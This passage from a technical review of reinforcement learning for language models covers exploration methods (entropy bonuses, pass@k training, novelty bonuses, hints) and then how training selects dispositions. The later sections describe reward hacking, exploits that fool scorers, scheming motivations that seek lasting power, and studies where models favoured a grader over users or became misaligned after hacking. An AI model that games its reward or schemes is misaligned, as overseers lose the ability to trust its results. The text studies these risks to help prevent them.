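leaving out logarithmic factors. $\varepsilon$ is the error rate allowed after training, and $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. When $\alpha$ falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the term $1/\alpha$ grows from 10 to 10,000.

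When the starting model is no better than random, the number of checks needed to find a right answer grows, in the worst case, with the number of possible answers. An answer of $N$ tokens with $k$ choices each has $k^N$ possible versions, or $10^{20}$ for 20 tokens with ten choices each. This limit applies to any method whose only feedback is whether the complete answer is right. Feedback on every token reduces the factor to about $Nk$, or 200 in this example, because the model can get one token right before moving on to the next.

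When results are averaged over many prompts, the hardest group matters most. If, for 5% of prompts, the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly, getting the error rate well below 5% can take millions of checks, however well the model does on the rest.

These results assume that the model's features are fixed and only a final linear layer learns, that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and that a single set of weights separates right tokens from wrong ones. Real maths problems have many correct solutions, and RL usually changes the whole network. The barrier is also a worst case, in which success on easy prompts doesn't help with hard ones, though it did help in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments. The theorems therefore show that a run with a tiny starting probability needs either easier problems that teach something useful for the hard ones, or feedback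 before the final answer.

### Prompts that start with no successes

Several studies have followed such prompts through training, with very different results. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3,795 prompts that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. The model eventually solved about 65% of them.

That figure can overstate learning because it is cumulative. A prompt counts as solved from its first success onwards, even if the model later fails on it again. A model with a constant success rate of 2% would solve 80% of such prompts at least once in ten further rounds of eight attempts, without learning anything. The training method also rewarded answers that were common within the group, without checking them against correct answers. It can't have reinforced the first correct answers for being correct, so the gains must come from extra attempts,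 better reasoning in general, or both.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a stricter test, following 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed to solve in 64 attempts. After 1,200 GRPO steps, the model still failed all eight new attempts on more than 75% of them, with little progress after about step 400. Much of the difference from Ye and colleagues' result probably comes from how the problems were selected. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row, but only a 4% chance of failing it 64 times in a row.

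In *sGPO* (2026), the share of prompts that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model left unsolved fell from 37.6% to 29.6% after one pass through the data. Together, these results suggest that training lets a model solve some initially unsolved prompts, but prompts with no success in dozens of attempts usually stay unsolved under ordinary GRPO.

A model can also get mixed results on a prompt and still not improve on it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 prompts labelled "unlearnable" in five training runs. In 32% of their appearances, the group of eight answers contained both successes and failures, so a lack of usable groups can't be the whole explanation. The successes may have been guesses or contained little worth learning, but nobody can check because the runs didn't store the answers.

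*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that a model fails for many steps and then abruptly starts solving. Before the change, the failed answers to these prompts tend to have higher entropy near the beginning than answers to prompts that stay unsolved. If this holds for other models, this difference could identify which prompts are worth keeping while their reward is still zero.

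### Train, teach the components or supply examples

The first thing to check is how many successes to expect early in the run, because a late success leaves little time for reinforcement. A reasonable rule of thumb is to start ordinary RL if the first tenth of the run is expected to contain at least ten successes, spread over several prompts. In the example run of 1,024,000 rollouts, this means a success probability of about one in 10,000 per rollout. Testing for that probability takes 30,000 samples, or about 3% of the run's rollouts. The threshold of ten is a judgement, and Gemma's result shows that a run can succeed even when early successes are very rare.

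If the expected number is lower, the next task is to find out what is missing. Qu proposes taking a correct solution from a person or a stronger model, splitting it into steps and testing each step separately. The weakest step limits the overall success rate, so if three steps succeed 95%, 90% and 2% of the time, the third needs attention first.

A second test gives the model the first part of the solution and measures how often it completes the rest. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, giving Qwen3-1.7B more of a teacher's solution raised its pass@8 on the 147 problems from 2.2% with the least help to 85.4% with the most. If a small hint is enough, the model probably has the skills but doesn't find the right start.

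| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| At least ten early successes expected, and they hold up when read | Train |
| Too few successes, but easier versions of the task succeed | Train on a mixture of easy and hard versions, then measure the hard ones again |
| Too few successes, and a component fails on its own | Teach that component first, for example with SFT, then measure again |
| Too few successes, although every component works | Supply complete or partial solutions, then train |
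| Too few successes, and no correct solution is available | Improve the sampling, reward intermediate steps or choose another starting model |

Supplying examples can complement RL. Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO on the same Qwen model and dataset. On Minerva, with one attempt, DAPO scored 40.8% and SFT 36.0%, but with 256 attempts, SFT scored 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%. This fits the idea that examples enable the model to find solutions and RL then makes it find them reliably. Qu's results also fit this idea, as do Razin and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which a small amount of SFT was enough to make RL work.

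The same calculation applies to unwanted behaviour, since a run can only reinforce an exploit that it samples. Either estimate describes the starting model and soon goes out of date. Repeating the measurement at a few checkpoints, with fresh samples from the same prompts, shows whether the behaviour is becoming more likely before the change appears in the reward curve.

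## Making a run explore more

When sampling shows that a wanted behaviour is too rare for ordinary training, a developer can change the objective to keep the policy varied, change the prompts during training, or add text from an outside source. Changing the objective alters the samples least but works slowly. Prompts and outside text can produce the behaviour immediately, but the samples are further from what the model would write on its own. DAPO's higher clip limit and the unlikeliness reward are among the mildest changes to the objective.

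### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For a softmax policy, it pushes the logit of token $i$ by

$$\alpha\,p_i\,(-\log p_i - H).$$

The push is positive for every token with probability below $e^{-H}$. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best answer, C, gets a push of 0.0066$\alpha$, but a nonsense answer with the same probability would get the same push.

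This is a problem for language models, which choose among roughly 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them unusable at any point. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, argue that the damage grows with the length of the answer. If the bonus moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to unusable tokens at each step, an answer of $T$ tokens avoids all of them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that is 95% at 512 tokens and 44% at 8,192. The formula overstates the damage if a model can recover from a bad token, but experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fit the pattern. Weak bonuses helped on MATH when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every strength tested did harm when the limit was 4,096 or more. Across three tasks and two model sizes, a bonus with $\alpha = 0.001$ lowered the score in four of six cases, mostly by small amounts.

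Huang and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy only over the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. This version beat plain PPO in all six cases, by 0.75 to 2.92 percentage points on the maths and Countdown tasks. The restriction protects long answers but excludes very rare choices. In the example, A and B hold 99.9% of the probability, so the bonus would not make C more likely.

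The strength of the bonus also matters. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, found that a moderate fixed bonus raised accuracy when they trained on competition problems and lowered it on grade-school problems. Their adaptive version sets a target at a fixed fraction of the run's initial entropy. It strengthens the bonus when entropy is below the target and weakens it when entropy is above. Each prompt's share of the bonus is proportional to

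$$\frac{\max(0,\ \rho - g)}{\rho},$$

where $g$ is the group's success rate and $\rho$ a cut-off. With $\rho = 0.5$, a prompt solved in one of eight attempts gets 75% of the full bonus, and a prompt solved at least half the time gets none.

On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adaptive entropy bonus raised average pass@1 from 43.9% with GRPO to 51.1%, and pass@32 from 64.0% to 72.5%. Clip-Cov achieved most of this gain without an entropy bonus, reaching 50.1% and 70.6% in the same comparison.

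### Training directly for pass@k

Pass@k training maximises a prompt's pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$, instead of its single-attempt success rate $p$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p.$$

Ordinary policy-gradient training follows $\nabla_\theta\,p$, so the factor in front is the only difference. GRPO has its own factor, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives this factor as about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

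| Success rate | Factor for pass@8 | Factor for GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 3.3 |

GRPO emphasises very easy and very hard prompts equally, whereas pass@8 training almost ignores prompts that the model usually solves. Pass@8 training still can't help much with prompts that the model almost never solves, because the gradient of the solve probability, $\nabla_\theta\,p$, is tiny there. For a policy that chooses between one right and one wrong answer, the gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is $kp(1-p)^k$. This is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$, which is 11% for pass@8, compared with 50% for ordinary training.

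*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) optimizes pass@k by changing the rewards, which works with any policy-gradient method. In a group of $n$ rollouts, each correct one gets $k/n$. Each wrong one gets $k/n$ times the probability that $k-1$ rollouts drawn at random from the rest of the group include a correct one. With $n = 16$ and $k = 8$, a single correct rollout gets 0.50 and the wrong ones get 0.23. With four correct, the wrong ones get 0.47. With nine or more correct, all rewards are equal, so training stops concentrating the policy on its most likely solution to that prompt. If all 16 rollouts fail, the prompt still provides no training signal.

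The largest gains came on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual patterns, though even these were very hard for the models tested. With ordinary training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once and had a pass@1 of 2.0% on held-out puzzles. With $k = 8$, these figures were 84% and 26.7%. With the best entropy bonus from a small sweep, they were 25% and 4.0%.

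On maths, where the starting model already solved many problems, pass@k training with $k = 8$ gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a higher pass@16 than ordinary training (61.9% compared with 56.8%) but a lower pass@1 (48.6% compared with 51.2%). Walder and Karkhanis avoided this trade-off in a further run by training with $k = 8$ for 1,500 steps and then with $k = 1$.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how pass@k training can lower pass@1. For any one prompt, the pass@1 and pass@k gradients point in the same direction, so the conflict must come from combining prompts. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that helps a hard prompt can harm easy ones, and pass@k training gives the hard prompt more influence. In five runs with $k = 8$ on a small Qwen maths model, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while pass@1 fell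 from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the two average gradients fell from +0.03 to −0.25 over training, so by the end they pointed in partly opposite directions.

If a run also has a KL penalty, pass@k training aims for a lower success rate even on a single prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy still multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, but the penalty's effective strength becomes

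$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where $p^*$ is the final success rate. In the earlier example, correct answers started at a probability of 0.0001, and the best policy for pass@1 with $\beta = 0.1$ raised it to 69%. For pass@8 the best value is only 28%, because eight attempts at 28% already succeed 93% of the time.

### Bonuses for rare answers and new representations

A novelty bonus raises the reward of rollouts that differ from earlier ones or from the rest of their group. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, measure novelty by the final answer. Counting whole texts would be hopeless, but their starting models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even with many samples. If $N$ is the number of times an answer to this question has come up, the bonus is

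$$b = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

An answer seen 100 times gets a bonus of 0.1. The update applies only to the reasoning tokens before the answer, to stop the model from collecting bonuses by writing arbitrary final answers.

This bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test scores, probably because it keeps rewarding wrong answers the run has already ruled out. To fix this, the researchers subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus before its fourth appearance and a negative one after it. Groups with only correct answers get no bonus, because the penalty for repetition would otherwise discourage correct answers. Averaged over three seeds, this version beat GRPO at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32. A variant that penalises repetition only within the current batch gave a better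 balance between accuracy and variety at test time.

Song and colleagues also found that training reduced the variety of answers to questions the model had not yet solved. Those questions gave no reward signal, so the drop in variety must have spread from solved questions through the shared weights. Bonuses on unsolved questions counteract this directly. But final answers are a poor guide to variety when many strategies lead to the same answer or when the answer is a proof.

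Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty inside the model instead. They average the last layer's internal state over all tokens of a rollout, which gives a vector $h_i$, and add

$$\beta\,h_i^\top\Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

to its reward, with the sum running over the group. Take eight rollouts with vectors of length 1, seven of them identical and the eighth at a right angle to the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, each of the seven gets $\beta/8$ and the eighth gets $\beta/2$.

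On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts as a GRPO model with 256. The unlikeliness reward did slightly better with fewer than 64 attempts and worse with more. A vector can also be unusual because the text is confused or in another language. If the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO's normalisation, the model will learn from novelty alone in groups where every answer is wrong, so the rollouts with the highest bonuses are worth reading.

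### Why a correct weighting can erase a hinted rollout

Changing the prompt can make a rare strategy common at once, but it makes the rollouts off-policy even if the weights are perfectly fresh. The sampler writes answer $y$ with a hint $h$, while the model will later have to work from the bare prompt $x$. The exact importance weight is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)}.$$

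Suppose a hint raises the probability of a decisive step from one in 10,000 to one in two and changes nothing else. In 10,000 hinted rollouts, the step appears about 5,000 times, each with an importance weight of 0.0002, for a total weight of 1. In 10,000 ordinary rollouts, it appears about once, with a weight of 1. Exact importance weighting therefore gives the same average update as training without the hint. The update is less noisy, but the model learns the step no faster on average.

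Token-level weights don't solve this, because the tokens in the decisive step get the tiny ratio while routine tokens keep their full weight. PPO clipping and masked importance sampling don't restore the step's weight either. A trainer that computes both the old and the new probabilities from the bare prompt gets a ratio of 1, which keeps the sample but hides the mismatch, as ignoring the temperature setting does.

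A method can learn the step faster only by giving the sample more weight than its importance ratio. Its updates then no longer follow the gradient of the unhinted model's expected reward, and the methods below introduce this bias in different ways.

### Strategy hints and general instructions

In May 2026, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, introduced a method in which each rollout may get a short hint naming a strategy, such as "Generating functions". A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, writes two hints per problem in advance without having to solve the problem. Half of the rollouts on average get no hint. The advantage, before normalisation, compares a hinted rollout both with others that had the same hint and with the whole group:

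$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r_h) + \lambda\,(\bar r_h - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r_h$ is the average reward under the hint and $\bar r$ that of the group. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the usual comparison with the group mean. The experiments used 1.1, which slightly favours successes from hints that work more often.

Normal RL updates improve the model's answers to the hinted prompts. To carry the behaviour over to the bare prompt, the method also maximises

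$$0.1\,\hat A_i\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the normalised advantage. This term has no importance ratio. In the example above, it gives the decisive step a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.0002, or 500 times as much. It also pushes down failed hinted answers that the unhinted model might never have written.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with hints and 8 rollouts per prompt reached an average pass@1 of 48.9% on five maths benchmarks. GRPO reached 45.4% with 8 rollouts and 48.7% with 32. Including the tokens used to write the hints, the hint method needed about a fifth of the tokens and 2.9 times less training compute than GRPO with 32 rollouts. Lee and colleagues list only one random seed, and GRPO scored 45.1% with 64 rollouts, so gaps of a few points may partly be noise. Random hints worked better than the highest-ranked ones, which suggests the benefit came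 more from variety than from good advice.

In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (August 2026) gave each of five rollouts in a group of eight a different instruction and gave the other three none. They used the same instructions for every problem, including one to look for a symmetry that reduces the number of cases. RL improved the instructed model, and the version without instructions learned by distillation to imitate the correct rollouts.

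Rewarding the uninstructed version directly, with importance weights, made training unstable, and more and more answers hit the length limit. Distilling both correct and incorrect rollouts scored 12.9% below DAPO in a single run. Keeping only correct rollouts avoids both problems, but the model also learns any invalid steps in rollouts that happen to reach the correct answer.

The method raised average pass@1 from DAPO's 24.4% to 25.6% with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and five seeds. It brought no gain with a 4-billion-parameter model. Sampling the models with and without the instructions before RL fine-tuning would have predicted this difference. The instructions raised pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% for the smaller model and lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for the larger one. This test needs no training, so it makes sense to run it before adopting any set of instructions.

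The extra exploration did not produce a more varied model. The trained small model had a pass@256 of 47.5% without instructions, slightly below DAPO's 48.3%. It reached 50.8% with instructions, so it still needed the right prompt to find some solutions.

### Partial solutions and demonstrations

Hints that name a strategy don't help if the model can't carry it out. A stronger hint is part of a solution, which *POPE* (2026) supplies for hard problems. If the model continues from this opening and only its own tokens are trained, every importance ratio is 1 at the first update. The starting point still introduces bias, because the model practises from a position it would rarely reach and doesn't learn to write the opening. Shortening the opening during training gradually removes this bias, provided the model keeps succeeding.

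LUFFY, a 2025 method, adds complete solutions from a stronger model to the GRPO group. A correct solution gives the group a success even if every attempt by the model being trained fails, so a prompt that would otherwise produce no update now produces one.

LUFFY treats the stronger model's probability for each token as 1, so the importance ratio is simply the learner's probability $p$. This would still almost erase the unfamiliar tokens. LUFFY therefore replaces $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is 0.1. The gradient of the token's log-probability then has the weight

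$$\frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2}.$$

For a token with probability 0.001, this weight is 0.0098 instead of 0.001, and for one with probability 0.9 it is 0.09 instead of 0.9. This gives unfamiliar tokens more influence and familiar ones less, but it also trains the learner partly to imitate someone else's style. If imitation moves the policy far from its starting point, it may also cause the kind of forgetting that SFT causes.

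Both approaches depend on a supply of correct solutions. Lee and colleagues object that these are expensive to collect, and that it is unclear how models learn to solve problems without the help. Measuring success on the prompt alone at every checkpoint tests the second objection. If only the success rate with help rises, the model is learning to use the help.

### Telling strategies apart from wording

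A model can write sixteen proofs that differ in wording but use the same idea. Token entropy doesn't distinguish variety in wording from variety in strategy, and a higher temperature mostly changes the wording. Several other measures track variety in strategy more closely.

- **Distinct final answers.** These are easy to count and useful on unsolved problems, but they miss different routes to the same answer.
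- **Internal representations.** They work on any text, but the distance between two vectors has no fixed meaning, so it needs checking against examples that people have sorted.
- **A model as judge.** Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini groups of eight solutions and asked how many conceptually distinct strategies they contained, ignoring phrasing and small differences in calculation. On 200 problems, strategy hints more often increased the count than reduced it.
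- **Recorded actions.** For agents, one can compare which files they open, which tools they call and in what order.

Simply counting strategies gives too much weight to rare ones. If a judge sorts 16 rollouts into four strategies used 13, 1, 1 and 1 times, the count is 4. The exponential of the entropy of these shares is 2.0, which better describes a group dominated by one approach.

The judge should also be tested to check that it counts paraphrases of one solution as one strategy, and solutions that people consider different as separate strategies. The hints should be removed before judging, because a model may say it will use generating functions and then do the same calculation as before. It also helps to count strategies separately among correct answers, since a run can look varied only because it fails in many ways.

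### Wider search also finds more exploits

A search for unusual successes can find ways to fool the scorer as well as real solutions, and it can't separate them because both score well. An exploit that occurs on average once in a million rollouts has a 64% chance of appearing in a run of 1,024,000 rollouts. If wider exploration makes it ten times as likely, it should appear about ten times in that run. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude reward hacking from their study, so the gains they report don't account for this risk.

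Pass@k training adds to the risk by emphasising the prompts where real successes are rarest, since scoring errors can outnumber them there. If the scorer accepts one attempt in 1,000 on such a prompt, the prompt's weight relative to one with a 50% success rate is about 127 times higher under pass@8 than under ordinary training. Novelty bonuses can increase the reward for an exploit when it first appears, and distilling "correct" rollouts copies any exploit that passed the check.

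The scorer should therefore be tested against known exploits and plausible wrong answers before the search is widened. During the run, hidden tests and a separate count of exploits show whether new successes are real. If the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, *What Broke & Why* recommends looking at the parts of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour. Comparing the number of exploits per genuine success with and without the exploration method shows whether the method increases the proportion of exploits or only finds more exploits and genuine successes at the same ratio.

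### Choosing a first remedy

The following pairings are a judgement based on separate experiments. The mildest change that addresses the diagnosis is preferred here because stronger ones use more resources and introduce more bias.

| Diagnosis | First remedy | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but hidden tests don't improve | Repair the scorer before exploring further | Exploits per genuine success |
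| Most groups have uniform scores, though some prompts give mixed results | Dynamic sampling or better-chosen prompts | Rollouts per useful group |
| Entropy falls quickly while many prompts remain unsolved | A higher upper clip limit, then an adaptive entropy bonus limited to likely tokens | Answer length and incoherent text |
| Hard prompts have occasional successes but improve slowly | Pass@k training, lowering $k$ to 1 later | Pass@1 on easy prompts |
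| Rare correct solutions disappear during training | The unlikeliness reward or a representation bonus | Unusual but invalid answers |
| The model repeats the same wrong answers | A bonus for rare answers | Arbitrary guesses |
| Answers vary in wording but not in strategy | Strategy hints, if they raise the starting model's pass@k | Success without the hint |
| No successes in many samples, although the component skills work | Partial solutions, then demonstrations | Success on the bare prompt, and forgetting |

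## Predicting which dispositions a run will leave behind

Two models can earn the same reward in training and still have different dispositions. One may write honest programs and special-case a test only when the test is faulty, while the other looks for whatever raises its score. They behave alike until they meet a situation that training didn't cover.

### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats RL as a process that selects *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. A pattern can be as narrow as a circuit that makes a robot grab rubbish when it sees some. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the model would act differently without it.

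The central claim is that a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Which patterns gain influence also depends on *priors*, meaning everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as habits from pretraining.

Training can strengthen a pattern that isn't directed at the reward itself. Suppose a pattern favours actions that raise the copy of the reward stored in a log file. If the model edits the file, training doesn't strengthen the pattern, because the optimiser doesn't use that copy. But if passing the tests is the easiest way to raise the logged number, the real reward rises as well and training strengthens the pattern.

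Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a *motivation* if it favours actions that the model predicts will lead to a certain outcome. The term describes only how inputs relate to outputs and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a desire. They list motivations that could each earn the maximum reward for a coding agent whose reward combines passed tests with a score from a reward model.

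| Motivation | Why training favours it | Expected behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something closely tied to it (*reward-seeking*) | More reward means more reinforcement | Probably keeps following local incentives |
| A long-term goal that requires influence later (*scheming*) | High reward preserves the pattern until deployment | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of narrower motivations (a *kludge*) | Each part earns reward in some training situations | Depends on the parts, and may resemble training |

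The developer's intended motivation is missing from the table because it usually earns less than the maximum reward. An agent that only tries to pass correct tests earns less than one that also passes the faulty tests. Training may still produce the intended motivation if its prior is strong enough, since RL rarely optimises behaviour to the maximum.

The priors favour different dispositions. One simple motivation that covers every situation may take fewer parameters than a patchwork of narrow habits. Scheming is favoured by number, because a great many long-term goals would lead to it. Narrow habits, however, are faster because they skip any reasoning about reward or deployment.

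Mallen and Shlegeris also remark that many current models probably finish RL without learning some hacks that the reward would favour, because they never explored them during training. So a motivation's fitness matters only if the model is likely enough to sample the resulting behaviour during the run. A model's existing dispositions can also influence what it samples, so training may never reward or penalise the alternatives.

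Oliver Habryka objected that the theory omits reflection, through which a model might change its motivations by reasoning about them. Mallen agreed that the omission was important and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He also clarified that all the motivations in the table lead to the same training behaviour if the model is competent enough. Seeing a model hack its tests therefore doesn't establish which of these motivations it has.

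Another weakness is that the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. If a highly rewarded motivation fails to appear, one can always attribute its absence to the priors. Better predictions require estimates of how often a trait occurs and how much reward comes with it.

### How a trait's rate changes

The *Price equation* from evolutionary theory addresses a similar problem. It splits the change in a trait's average into a selection part, which is the covariance between the trait and fitness, and a transmission part, which covers systematic differences between ancestors and their descendants. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the equation to human institutions.

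A version for RL follows from a simple update rule. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ shows the trait and 0 otherwise, so the trait rate $q$ on a prompt is the average of $z$ under the policy. Suppose the update multiplies the probability of each answer by $1+\eta\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, $r(y)$ the answer's reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Adding up the new probabilities of all answers with the trait gives

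$$\Delta q = \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r, z) = \eta\,q(1-q)\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

Here $r_1$ is the average reward of answers with the trait, and $r_0$ is the average reward of answers without it. If 10% of answers contain a certain phrase, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 40% of the time, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018. Training makes the phrase more common even if it doesn't help answers succeed.

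The relation is exact for this update rule when the averages cover all possible answers. It has no transmission term, because a given text either has the trait or doesn't. The relation also holds for the best policy under a KL penalty if the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to average 1, replaces the rule above and that factor's covariance with the trait replaces $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)$.

Ordinary policy gradients don't follow the rule exactly. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the rule with a step size of 1 would raise the probability of C by 49% and that of B by 9%. The plain gradient on the logits, with the same step size, raises B by 1.7% and C by only 0.8%, because it gives common answers extra weight. Shared weights, clipping and the optimiser cause further deviations, and a finite batch adds noise. The covariance is therefore only a first estimate of how training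 will change a trait.

The covariance also has to be measured within each prompt. *Cultural multilevel selection* splits selection into a part between groups and a part within them. In RL, the groups are prompts, but the trainer decides how often each prompt appears, so differences between prompts exert no selection pressure on the policy.

Suppose a model writes code in 80% of its answers to easy problems and 20% of its answers to hard ones. It solves 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, whether or not it writes code. Pooled over equal numbers of both, answers with code succeed 74% of the time and answers without it 26%. This looks like strong pressure towards code, although the covariance between writing code and success is zero within every prompt. A dashboard that pools all rollouts makes this error. GRPO avoids it by comparing answers within each prompt's group, though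 dividing by the group's standard deviation still changes how much each prompt counts.

### A common hack and a very rare one

A run of 250 updates, each with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, produces 256,000 rollouts. If a hack works on every prompt and the starting model produces it once in 5,000 rollouts, it should appear about 51 times even without reinforcement. If the starting rate is one in ten million, the hack has a 2.5% chance of appearing at all.

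The covariance formula alone understates the difference between these cases. For small steps, it implies that the log-odds of a trait, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, grow by about $\eta\,(r_1-r_0)$ per update. Going from one in 5,000 to one in two takes an increase of 8.5, while starting from one in ten million takes 16.1. With infinitely many samples, the rarer hack would therefore need not quite twice as many updates. In a real run of this size, the odds are about 39 to 1 that it is never rewarded at all.

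The common hack can seem harmless for a long time after it starts to spread. The table shows its rate if its log-odds rise by 2 between checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait rate | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7.5% | 37% | 82% |

The hack's growth rate depends on how well the model does without it. If the hack always passes and honest attempts pass 20% of the time, $r_1-r_0$ is 0.8. If honest attempts improve to 90%, the difference drops to 0.1 and the hack spreads an eighth as fast. But the reward never favors an honest answer over the hack, so the hack can remain even after the model has learned to pass without it.

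Large runs sample much rarer behaviour. Lambert puts the RL run for the Beam model at more than 100 million rollouts. If a hack had a starting rate of one in ten million on all the prompts, it would be expected to appear about ten times in that run. A small pilot run can therefore contain no examples of a hack that will appear in the full run.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

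*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during RL. The researchers, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified it across RL pipelines and models. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about trait rates with measurements, and to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that remedies can address them.

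TSD predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough additional variety makes up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking, so that it still dominates by the end of training. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when variety and initial probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

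A cruder calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a task-specific trick starts out 10,000 times as likely on any one task as a general habit of working out what the scorer rewards, and both earn the same reward. Suppose also that a behaviour reinforced throughout the run gains a total of 20 in its logit.

With a single task, the trick and the general habit both gain 20, so the trick keeps its lead. With two tasks, each trick gains only 10 while the general habit gains 20 across both, so it ends up 2.2 times as likely as either trick. With ten tasks, it ends up about 6,600 times as likely.

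All of this depends on learning from one task carrying over to the others, as a comment on *Physics of RL* points out. If only a tenth of each update transfers, the general habit gains 3.8 over ten tasks instead of 20, while each trick gains 2 and remains about 1,650 times as likely as the habit. The comment adds that some motivations might spread because they improve quickly. For example, reasoning about the reward may work badly at first but help the model discover better strategies.

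The number of environments may also be a poor measure of variety. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers might use only a handful of reward functions. A thousand coding tasks with the same kind of test could then all reward the same narrow habit, and a model with a kludge of motivations, one for each reward function, could earn the maximum reward.

### Evidence on reward-seeking and hacks

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions more often followed the grader's preference.

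The test separates two motivations that normally produce the same behaviour. It also compares stages of the same run, which makes the amount of RL the most likely explanation for the trend. But a single run can't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

The effect may not be universal. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find it. This was a course project on a different model with a different RL run, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. Olmo may have had too little RL, or training that was too narrow. How firmly each model adopted the documents' beliefs also matters.

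Learning a hack can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of hacks and then trained them in real RL environments. According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), reward hacking led to misaligned behaviour on both safety tests and realistic agentic tasks. More diverse safety training reduced this misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions under which the model learns the hack.

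Because the models already knew about the hacks, this experiment shows what can happen once a run samples and rewards them, but not how often an ordinary run would discover them. The likelihood of discovery and its consequences need separate estimates, because a low likelihood isn't evidence that the consequences would be mild.

Misaligned behaviour can also depend on the situation. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an Anthropic model that was disposed to reward hack when it wrote code but behaved well in chat. A kludge would look like this. Tests that only use chat would miss the reward hacking.

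### How much the starting model decides

Eshuijs and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how safety training before RL affects the dispositions RL leaves behind. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on simulated conversations. Half of the simulated users were *gameable*, meaning they rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term, even if the advice was harmful. The other half rewarded roughly what a responsible developer would want.

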